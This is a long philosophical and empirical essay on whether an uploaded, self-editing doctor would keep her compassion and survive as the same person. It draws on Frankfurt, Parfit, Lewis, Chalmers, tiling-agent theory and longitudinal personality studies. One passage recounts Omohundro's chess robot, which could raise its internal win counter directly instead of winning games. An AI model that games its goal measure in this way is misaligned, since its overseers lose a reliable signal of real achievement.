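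In Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, as Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is whichever desire succeeds in producing action. The unwilling addict lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is pleased with his addiction and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade.

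If the unwilling addict and the willing addict became uploads with access to their own code, the unwilling addict would delete his craving and the willing addict would protect his. Their cravings might be equally strong, so strength alone doesn't determine which desires an upload will keep. The wanton doesn't care whether he has the craving, so he would edit it only if some passing desire led him to.

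Second-order desires can also conflict. Suppose the doctor wants to keep grieving for every child she loses, because she thinks each death deserves it, but also wants to become calmer so that she can sleep. An edit that dulled her grief would frustrate the first desire and satisfy the second. Comparing expected utilities gives no single answer, because she has no single U. Frankfurt thought that an unresolved conflict could leave a person with no preference about which desire should be their will, and that in severe cases it could paralyse the will or leave it to operate without the person's participation.

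A person can always ask whether they endorse their second-order desires too, and so on without limit. Frankfurt answered that people can end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires. That may settle the question for someone who can't edit herself, but a decisive commitment is also a state of the brain, and an upload could edit it like any other.

Omohundro expected a mind to resolve its internal conflicts before it began guarding its goals, but resolving them may be the most dangerous stage for an upload. Suppose the doctor has sometimes treated her own patients as ten times more important than strangers abroad, and at other times treated everyone alike. Two quite different utility functions then fit her behaviour about equally well. Goal preservation would protect whichever one the upload adopted, but it wouldn't help the upload choose between them.

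The upload might do better to leave its desires inconsistent. Bostrom pointed out that a clever bookmaker can exploit people with inconsistent beliefs, but that those who never meet one lose little and save themselves the effort of making their beliefs consistent. The same may be true of desires. An upload that left its desires alone would keep more of what the doctor cared about, but would have no clear standard for judging the next edit.

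### What access to the code changes

After a terrible night on the ward, a doctor may sincerely wish that she didn't care, but by the end of the week the wish has passed and she still cares. An upload that could edit its code in a minute might act on such a wish before it passed.

Suppose the upload wants to remove its compassion for one hour in every thousand, and acts on that wish in one of every hundred such hours. Its compassion would then last about eleven years on average, or about four days of calendar time if the upload runs a thousand times faster than a brain. If asked at a random moment before the edit, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of saying that it wanted to keep its compassion. Goal preservation protects a desire only if the agent wants to keep that desire whenever it can edit it.

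Another risk comes from desires that are partly about the agent's own feelings. Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. Omohundro therefore proposed defining the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. The doctor can't choose how her desires are defined, though. She wants children to recover, but she also wants the glow she feels when they do, and only the first desire gives her upload a reason not to produce the glow directly.

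### Gandhi's pills

A mind's goals can also drift without moods or mistakes, as Alexander's story about Gandhi shows. Gandhi earns a million dollars for each percentage point of his reluctance to murder that he gives up, and at every stage he will accept a drop of up to five points from his current level.

| Pills taken | Reluctance now | Lowest level he now accepts | Lowest level the original Gandhi accepts |
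|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 99 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Each pill lowers his reluctance by one point, and he will accept a drop of up to five. Because he measures the drop from his current level rather than his original one, he approves of every pill. After a hundred pills, he has raised $100 million and has no reluctance left.

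Gandhi can still preserve his goals here if he looks far enough ahead. Before the first pill, he can predict what his later selves will do and judge the whole sequence by his present desires. If he can't control them, he is choosing between no pills and a hundred, so he should refuse the first. Alexander finds this odd, because a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his reluctance might be almost indistinguishable from the original, and the million dollars would be practically free.

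A fixed stopping point gives Gandhi a third option, to take five pills and stop. He can commit to this by swearing an oath or, as in the version with the friend, by putting his possessions at risk. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* also explains how a limit can hold without any penalty. Alexander once meant to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight ten more minutes seemed harmless, as they did again at 12:10, and he played until sunrise. He solved this by treating midnight as the only believable place to stop. His choice at midnight was then between going to bed and playing all night, and he preferred to go to bed.

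If Gandhi thinks about his oath in this way, he will refuse the sixth pill. At 95 per cent he doesn't much mind falling to 94, but he would still be horrified to fall to zero. The limit works because he believes that once he passes it he won't stop anywhere else. It therefore helps to choose a limit that stands out from nearby ones, even if it is arbitrary. Alexander calls this a Schelling point. If 90 per cent seems just as good a place to stop, Gandhi can take the sixth pill and promise himself to stop there instead. In Alexander's telling, he is already eager to do so by the time he reaches 95.

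An upload would have trouble finding such a point. A rule against losing more than 5 per cent of its compassion is little use if nobody can measure compassion that precisely. A rule against editing a particular block of code is easier to check, but someone has to know that the block produces compassion and that edits elsewhere won't change what it does.

### Trusting a more capable successor

Gandhi knows what each pill will do, but a mind that makes itself more intelligent can't predict everything its successor will do, or it would already be as intelligent as the successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to an employer's problem with an employee, except that the employer designs the employee, who is much more intelligent. On their view, a mind that is part of the world it reasons about has no privileged access to its future self, which is another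 part of its environment.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that reason by formal proof, in a draft called *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will choose successors that have it too, so that it repeats like a tile on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument:

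1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will serve the goal.

The problem with the second step comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove such a conditional for every statement, including 0 = 1, would therefore prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, although it can often prove this about a weaker system. If each mind must prove its successor reliable in this way, each successor must reason with a weaker system than its predecessor's.

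*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent can't affirm that its own reasoning was sound even before the modification. The paper gives two ways to construct an endless series of agents, each able to justify activating the next, whose reasoning never falls below a set level. It describes both constructions as clever and somewhat unnatural. It also suggests letting the modified agent think but not act, which might mean restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Vinge's superhuman is similar because its growth happens outside the part that decides. An enhanced part of the doctor could propose treatments while an unaltered part decided whether to use them, but the unaltered part might not fully understand the proposals it had to judge.

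*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in certain ways. It offers two replacements that let an agent reflect on its own beliefs without contradiction, but they do not guarantee that its goals will last.

More recent work on successors mostly uses probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one stage of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would be in.

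Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses all its future responses at once. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every response doesn't have to trust anyone.

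Another theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. It knows that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, but not what they will be. This agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices about as well as if it knew what they were, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An enhancement that altered the doctor's general judgement would change far more than one response.

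In comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The post says the most accessible results will probably apply mainly to AI systems whose values are fully specified. It leaves the case that matters for uploads, people who are unsure of their own values, for later work. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, a follow-up paper called *Communication & Trust* drops the assumption that modifications are a separate class of actions with certain effects, and instead treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. The update calls this an incremental improvement.

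These theorems also leave out much of what could go wrong for the doctor, because they only cover whether an agent would want to modify itself. An engineer's mistake can alter an upload that wanted to stay the same.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

Bostrom thought an uploaded mind might inherit the motivations of the person it was copied from, and keep some of them even after enhancement had made it superintelligent. But he warned that its goals could easily become corrupted during uploading, or later during its operation and enhancement.

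Goal preservation would protect the doctor's compassion if the copy were accurate, but it could make matters worse if the copy were faulty. Suppose an error in the scan leaves the upload caring about the hospital's reputation rather than its patients. The upload would judge any proposed repair by its current desires, so it would resist it.

Even an undamaged upload might not know how to keep a goal when its understanding of the world changes. Bostrom noted that an agent may then have to translate its goals into new terms. The doctor wants her patients to live. If they later become uploads that merge and divide, her upload will have to decide whether a patient who has merged with three others is still alive. However much it wants to stay faithful to her original wish, it could have no way to find out which answer does so.

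An upload that rewrote itself in small steps might make a billion edits. To have a 90 per cent chance of never losing its goal, it would have to keep the risk per edit to about 1 in 9.5 billion, assuming the risks were independent. Ordinary human judgement is nowhere near that reliable, which is one reason the early work concentrated on formal proof. But a proof can't establish that the code preserves the doctor's goal unless someone has first defined that goal mathematically. Without such a definition, the upload could make far fewer edits or accept a much greater risk, and its choice would depend on how much it still wanted to cure disease.

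## Whether a person survives a change of desires

If the doctor's upload stops wanting to cure disease, the hospital has lost its researcher, but it is less clear that anyone has died. Yudkowsky told den Otter that losing every trace of his thoughts, emotions and original motives would be as final as shooting himself. However, people lose a few desires every year, and their families don't think they have died.

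The question is difficult partly because "the same person" has two meanings. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. If someone paints a white billiard ball red, it becomes qualitatively different but is still numerically the same ball. Similarly, a man may expect marriage to make him a different person and still expect to exist afterward. Any change of desires makes a person qualitatively different. The dispute is over whether the change can ever be so great that the earlier person no longer exists.

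### Bodies, mental links and life stories

On a bodily theory, a person's survival doesn't depend on her desires. Under what Parfit calls the physical criterion, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if enough of the earlier person's brain survives in the later person and nobody else also has enough of it. An illness that wiped out all the doctor's desires but left her brain alive would therefore not kill her, but destructive uploading would kill her even if the upload still wanted everything she had wanted.

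Psychological theories instead rely on links between mental states. John Locke proposed memory, but his view implies that people cannot forget things they have done. Parfit objected that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore added other direct links, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief or desire. These direct links make up psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Each desire that the upload has because the doctor had it is a direct link between them.

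Psychological theorists disagree about what may cause the links. The narrow version of the theory requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so it rules out surviving as an upload. On this version, a character also does not continue if "direct tampering with the brain" has changed it radically against the person's wishes, though it can continue through ageing and changes that people bring about in themselves. Wider versions allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit preferred these. Writing about teleportation, he compared the situation of the person who arrives, which is like an upload's, to that of a blind person with an artificial eye. If the eye reliably gives the same visual experiences as a natural one, it hardly matters whether we call the result seeing. The comparison is more convincing for copying than for editing. An artificial eye is valuable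 because it shows what a natural eye would have shown, but an edit that reliably replaces compassion with a love of astronomy does not preserve the compassion.

On a narrative theory, such as the one the philosopher Marya Schechtman developed in the 1990s, a person's experiences and actions belong to one life because the person understands them as parts of a single story, which has to make sense and fit the facts. A doctor who leaves medicine after losing too many patients can explain the change as part of such a story, but an upload whose interest in medicine vanished during a software update can say only when it happened.

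### What seven upgrades leave

Parfit counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct psychological links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Strong connectedness can't be identity, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness isn't. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and that earlier self to the one before it, but he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. He was still the same person, so the psychological theory has to rely on the chain of strong connections from day to day.

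Suppose each of the doctor's upgrades destroys a random 10 per cent of the upload's remaining links to every earlier stage. After n upgrades, the upload has 0.9ⁿ of its original links to the doctor, which is 53 per cent after six upgrades, 48 per cent after seven, 12 per cent after twenty and less than 1 per cent after forty-four. But each stage keeps 90 per cent of its links with the one before, far more than half, so the chain never breaks. If the upload began with 10,000 links to the doctor, it would probably have none left after a hundred upgrades, but according to the continuity theory it would still be her.

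This way of counting gives every link equal weight. The wish to cure disease might be one link in the 10,000, and an upgrade that destroyed only that link would preserve 99.99 per cent of the total. The doctor would survive the upgrade about as well as people survive a night's sleep, but the hospital would have lost everything it paid for. An upload with only a hundred links left, however, might still have the wish. If More was right that well-supported values outlast other desires, the links the hospital cares about would disappear more slowly than the rest.

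Parfit thought some links mattered more than others. He wrote that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". He also considered connectedness more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice. The doctor could therefore accept that the hundredth upload would be her and still reasonably care much less about its future than about her next upload's.

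### The Russian and his wife

In the simple count, no single desire can decide whether someone survives. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) had already described a man who thought some of his desires could. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist.

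In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document. Parfit thought she might well feel that he could not release her from her promise, because she had made it to a young man who no longer existed. His case differs from that of a smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, however much he begs. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, so the friend can refuse him without supposing that he has become someone else, whereas the Russian may be thinking clearly and simply want his estate.

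Parfit compared people to nations. Once historians know what the Norman Conquest did to England's people and institutions, they have nothing left to discover about whether the old nation survived it. On this "Complex View", a person's survival also consists of links that can be stronger or weaker. Parfit used the phrase "successive selves" to mean that these links had become weak, not that the young man had literally died. On the opposing "Simple View", any future person must be either wholly me or someone else.

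Parfit suggested that the Complex View makes it more plausible, though not certain, that an earlier self's promises do not bind a later self. The hospital might therefore be unable to hold the doctor's later selves to her promise. She could promise on behalf of all of them, but one could reply that people can bind only their present selves. Promises made to later selves are less of a problem, because anyone can promise to help a third party. So if the hospital had promised to maintain the doctor and all her later selves for a thousand years, it might still be bound by its promise when her later selves were no longer bound by hers.

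It is unclear how much weight the Russian's declaration should carry. If calling a desire essential makes losing it a kind of death, then a smoker who sincerely called smoking essential would die in this sense by quitting. Schechtman suggested a better test in a 2001 essay on what she called empathic access. She compared the Russian with a sober mother who was wild in her youth but still remembers that time with affection and lets it influence her a little. The mother's desires have changed as much as his, but she has kept some sympathy for the old ones. By this test, an upload that had taken up astronomy but still felt some pull towards a sick child would be closer to the doctor than one that remembered her compassion only as a fact about her.

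### Methuselah's ambitions

David Lewis thought that any two stages of one person must be directly connected, and that a chain of connections through the stages between them is not enough. In his 1976 paper *Survival and Identity*, he imagined Methuselah living for 969 years while new memories crowd out the old. At 120 Methuselah is still somewhat interested in the ambitions he had at 40, but by 170 he no longer cares about them. He learns that setting goals too far ahead is futile.

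Lewis supposed, for simplicity, that the connections last exactly 137 years. Each 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then a complete person, so Methuselah at 100 and at 400 are different people who have had the same body. Because a stretch can begin at any moment, the body also contains many overlapping people at once. Lewis tried to soften this by counting people who share their present stage as one, so that there is only one Methuselah at any given time. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) contrasts his view with the standard psychological theory, on which a future person can be you without any direct connections to you now.

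An upload that changed at Methuselah's rate would go through about seven such lifetimes during the hospital's contract. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, each lifetime would last about fifty days. Lewis would describe the change that Vinge compares to diluted dye as one person ending and another beginning. His view fits the feeling that someone with none of my memories or aims isn't me, but it requires him to accept that many overlapping people exist. The continuity theory doesn't require this, but it allows people to survive without anything they would recognise as their own.

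### A reason to want the later life

The doctor could survive the change and still have no reason to look forward to her later life. Bernard Williams's condition that a future life must be suitably related to a person's present aims rests on a distinction he drew in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) between two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive. If the doctor is going to be alive tomorrow, she would rather not have toothache, but this gives her no reason to be alive tomorrow. Williams called the others categorical desires. Her wish to see the end of malaria is categorical because it gives her a reason to stay alive until then. The life of a later self with entirely different aims would not help fulfil that wish, so she has no reason now to want that life, even if it would be hers.

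The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that this holds a very long life to a stricter standard than an ordinary one. A young woman who loves the noise of a city can look forward to a quiet old age in the country, though she would find it dull now. Fischer thought that what matters is how the change comes about. If her tastes change through experience and reflection, she can welcome the new tastes before she has them.

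This is persuasive for people who want to be changed by what they learn. The distant life would serve their present aim of continuing to learn, so they may even satisfy Williams's condition. It doesn't help a doctor whose only reason for uploading is to work on malaria.

Williams himself had given a reason to doubt that present aims are all that count. In a 1970 essay, he imagined someone telling him that he would be tortured the next day, but would first lose his memories and character. He thought he would still be frightened, and that the prospect of losing them would hardly comfort him. If I can fear a future pain that has nothing to do with my present aims, it is hard to see why I can't also hope for a future pleasure. The example also supports the bodily theory, since the victim would share almost nothing with him except a body.

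### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

The discussion so far has assumed that the upload is the doctor unless later changes end her life, but bodily theorists deny that the upload is ever the doctor. Chalmers answers them with a case in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. After a month it seems obvious that he is still Dave. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is also the same person after a hundred months, when no neurons remain. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month he died or, if the surgeons replace one neuron at a time, which replacement killed him.

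Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake, he has a single stream of consciousness throughout, which is a very strong reason to think that one person has lived through the process. It is also hard to see why the process should become fatal if the surgeons finish in hours or seconds, and replacing the whole brain at once differs little from replacing it in seconds.

The best argument against that last step concerns a scan that leaves the brain intact. This results in two minds, BioDave and DigiDave, who both want to go home to the same family. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should have the house. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave doesn't seem enough to make him Dave. One reply is that Dave survives as whichever candidate continues him most closely, which makes his survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply based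 on Parfit's work, that Dave survives as both without being identical to either. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident about the gradual method, which never produces a second candidate.

In Parfit's version of the two-Daves case, a scanner on Earth sends a traveller's blueprint to Mars but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days to live. His replica tells him over an intercom that he loves the traveller's wife, will help to raise the children and will finish the traveller's book. The traveller finds it only a little consoling that all his desires have survived, because he is still going to die. Parfit argued that he should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. Whether he has reason to agree depends very much on what he wants from survival. His wish to see the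 book finished gives him some reason, but his wish to see his children again himself does not.

Someone can also resist the gradual argument by holding that survival comes in degrees. Each month's Dave would survive almost completely in the next, but less and less of the original would remain. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be killing us too. This is a good answer for Dave, who loses no memory or desire at any step, but it is weaker for enhancement. Chalmers thinks a person would probably survive a complete redesign of their mind if the engineers changed one component at a time and kept "reasonable psychological continuity" throughout. But the doctor loses a tenth of her links at every upgrade, and these losses accumulate. One could consistently believe that Dave survives a hundred replacements and that she does not survive a hundred upgrades.

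Others reject even Dave's survival. Wang (2026) argues that consciousness is tied to the particular material conditions that produce it, so if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me".

Most philosophers seem to share the pessimists' conclusion. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives. Of roughly a thousand who answered, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival. Opinion was more evenly split on teleportation with new matter, which 40 per cent considered death and 35 per cent survival. Yet 44 per cent favoured a psychological theory of identity and only 19 per cent a biological one. Doubts about machine consciousness may partly explain why fewer philosophers favoured survival through uploading than favoured a psychological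 theory, since only 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The question did not mention gradual replacement, which might have led more of them to favour survival.

Chalmers reports that respondents' answers in the 2009 survey tended to follow their theory of personal identity. Among supporters of a psychological theory, 67 per cent thought a teleported person would survive and 22 per cent thought they would die. Among supporters of a biological theory, the figures were 12 and 70 per cent.

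### What people judge

Psychologists have put similar cases to people who are not philosophers. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions, then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost his desires, and also 3.7 when he had lost the memories of his life. The average passed the neutral point of 4 only when he had lost his moral conscience, reaching 4.8.

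In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Strohminger and Nichols deliberately kept moral desires out of the desires category, so its figure is less reassuring than it looks. The doctor's concern for patients is closer to "empathy for the suffering of others", which scored 64.

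In 2015 the same researchers studied 248 people whose relatives had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?*, most were the patients' spouses or partners, and all saw the patients often. They reported on the patients' symptoms, personality and moral character, and on whether, for example, the patient seemed like a stranger. Change in moral character was the main predictor of whether they felt the patient was no longer the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, disrupted perceived identity the most. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* treats the 2014 results as a challenge to theories of psychological continuity that do not distinguish enough between traits.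 But a husband who has become callous may seem like a stranger because the marriage has broken down, and the 2015 study could not fully separate a perceived change of identity from a damaged relationship.

The direction of a moral change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, drew on the case of the railway worker whose friends called him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain. Half of 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated his identity on a scale from 1 (he was still the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 3.26 for the change for the worse and 2.61 for the change for the better, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

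Tobia had another 140 people read either Parfit's story of the Russian or a reversed version, in which a young man opposed to socialism later wants to give the land away. The averages were 3.63 and 2.85, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. This result is harder to interpret than the first, because the second change is an improvement only to readers who side with the peasants, and because the question also linked the Russian's identity to whether his wife had to keep her promise. In all four groups, the average answer was on the "same person" side of the scale, so most readers probably did not share the wife's feeling that her husband had gone.

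The effect matters for enhancement because people usually choose changes they regard as improvements. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* urges care here because many of the most important decisions in neuroethics are about enhancement or decline. If an edit made the doctor less attached to individual patients and better at allocating beds, an administrator might see her as more herself than ever, while a patient might see her as a changed person.

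These intuitions may not be about survival. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that the experiments confuse being the same person with being similar. *The moral self and moral duties* tested this by asking what people would owe to someone who had changed. It concluded that similarity could not explain all the earlier results, but that its own design could not fully separate similarity from identity. *One—But Not the Same* points out that "same person" has several ordinary uses, which the experiments did not distinguish. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe suggests a way to make sense of the conflict: we may judge persons by two standards, just as we might say that someone who publishes dull experiments for money is a scientist in one sense but not truly a scientist. The cruel Phineas would then be Phineas in one sense but not in the other.

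Even if participants did mean numerical identity, Tobia points out that either the direction of a change helps determine who someone is, or it shouldn't matter and their intuitions are poor evidence. The first option is hard to accept, because a Phineas who became cruel would presumably still owe the taxes he owed before the change. The participants were also judging other people, and a man who has lost his conscience might not notice that anything is missing.

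### What the doctor can infer

The theories give different answers about whether the doctor survives:

| Theory | Exact copy, brain destroyed | Living brain, every desire slowly replaced | A hundred upgrades to an upload, each keeping 90 per cent of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | No | Yes | No, she died in the scan |
| Psychological continuity, from any reliable cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's direct connectedness | Yes | Yes, if enough other links remain | No |
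| Narrative | If the copy can carry on her story | If she can make sense of the changes | If it can make sense of the changes |

None of these theories implies that a change of desires in itself ends a person's existence, and the bodily theory allows a person to survive a complete change. Keeping every desire doesn't guarantee survival either, because on the bodily theory a perfect copy of the doctor would be a different person with the same desire to cure malaria. The hospital can ignore survival and consider only what the upload wants, but the doctor can't if she hopes to be there herself. If she thinks the bodily theory has an even chance of being true, she has good reason to put off a destructive scan until she is close to death, even if she is sure that it would preserve her desires.

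## Evidence from human lives, altered brains and brain emulation

The evidence is indirect, because nobody has repeatedly enhanced a human mind and tracked its desires. Most of it comes from psychologists who have followed ordinary people for decades, and from the many patients whose desires changed after doctors gave them drugs or electrodes. Attempts to copy the brains of small animals add a little more.

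### Keeping one's rank and staying the same

Psychologists measure the stability of a trait in two main ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, so it is high when people who scored above their peers the first time do so again. Mean-level change is the change in the group's average score.

| | At 30 | At 60, if everyone hardens | At 60, if two trade places |
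|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| A surgeon she trained with | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| A radiologist she trained with | 5 | 2 | 9 |

If all three people become less compassionate but stay in the same order, rank-order stability is perfect. If the doctor swaps scores with one of the others, the average stays at 7, even though her compassion has nearly halved. The hospital needs to know about the doctor's own score, which neither rank-order stability nor the average provides.

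*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) pooled data from 178,503 people on how stable their rank order on personality traits was over time. Stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. Earlier reviews had suggested that it kept rising for much longer. If the newer result is right, someone who waits until 50 to upload will not have a much more settled personality than someone who uploads at 30.

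People keep changing after the plateau, and over a long life the changes add up. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school and 50 years later. The correlation averaged 0.31 after correction for measurement error, so scores at 16 account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores at 66. Traits had shifted by half a standard deviation on average, mostly towards maturity. Depending on the trait, 20 to 60 per cent of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

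The longest study of this kind began in Scotland around 1950, when teachers rated 1,208 pupils of about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and the desire to excel. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), 174 of the survivors rated themselves at 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The teachers' ratings barely predicted the later ones. The largest positive correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. A more complex model, which combined the two later ratings and tried to remove the effect of each kind of rater's habits, gave 0.26 for the trait "stability of moods" and 0.22 for conscientiousness. Only the first was statistically significant.

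Something of the 14-year-old may still survive, because the ratings were too imprecise to rule it out. The teachers had answered one question per characteristic, and different people did the second ratings. Even at 77, the participants' ratings of themselves correlated only modestly with their friends' ratings of them (0.26 to 0.48), so ratings made 63 years apart could not agree well either. Damian and colleagues, who asked the same people both times, found more stability.

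Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, used data from eight panels with 166,971 members in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated that average conscientiousness is 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15, and average extraversion 0.78 lower. They also added up the yearly rises and falls without letting them cancel, which gave 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness. Some of that total is probably noise, because errors in the yearly estimates also add to it. The distinction between net and total change still matters for an upload, because one that lost interest in medicine for two centuries and then regained it would show no net change despite missing two centuries of work.

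People also vary a lot around these averages. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 studies, found that at every age, people differ in how they change, so the doctor can't use the average to predict how she will change.

### What people value

Personality traits describe how someone usually thinks, feels and behaves. Surveys of basic values come closer to measuring final goals, because respondents report what matters to them in life. Most of these surveys use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which benevolence is care for people one is close to and universalism is concern for everyone. Schwartz groups these as "self-transcendence" and opposes them to power and achievement, which he calls "self-enhancement". The doctor's wish to cure malaria would probably count as universalism.

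Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured nine values in 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The average rank-order correlation was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Few people rethink their lives in a year, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must come from the questionnaire or from people's moods on the day. If nobody's values changed in the first year, the correlation over the other eleven, corrected for this noise, is 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83. At that rate it would fall a little below 0.2 after a century, though nobody knows whether it would keep falling or level off.

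Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. It was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials. A quarter of all participants had a correlation below 0.47, and at least one had almost exactly reversed their ranking.

Other surveys also find most of the change among the young. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people who were aged 20 to 28 at the start. The correlation between their earlier and later values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of peace activists and one of the general population, and found that all values kept changing until about age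 40. Self-transcendence rose with age and self-enhancement fell.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that altruism lasts, because the average German adult gains some concern for others with age, whereas den Otter expected a mind to lose it as it grew stronger. But as they age, Germans also raise children, bury their parents and feel their bodies weaken, so an upload that never ages might lack whatever causes the rise.

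### Expecting to stay the same

Anyone who commits to a very long plan has to predict what they will want, and there is some evidence that people underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, questioned more than 19,000 adults, most recruited through the website of a television show. In their first study, 7,519 people filled in a personality test either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on up to the age of 68. In every comparison, the older group remembered more change than the younger group expected. The same was true of values and simple preferences, such as a favourite food or a best friend.

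In a further experiment, 170 people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform next week. The hospital that pays today for a thousand years of the doctor's devotion to medicine is also relying on a current preference to last.

The psychologist Christian Jarrett (2013), in *The "End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of themselves. They had a partial answer. A separate American survey had tested 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart, and the scores agreed at 0.52. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own sample, present and remembered personality agreed at 0.51, while present and predicted personality agreed at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little, although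 the two samples had taken different tests.

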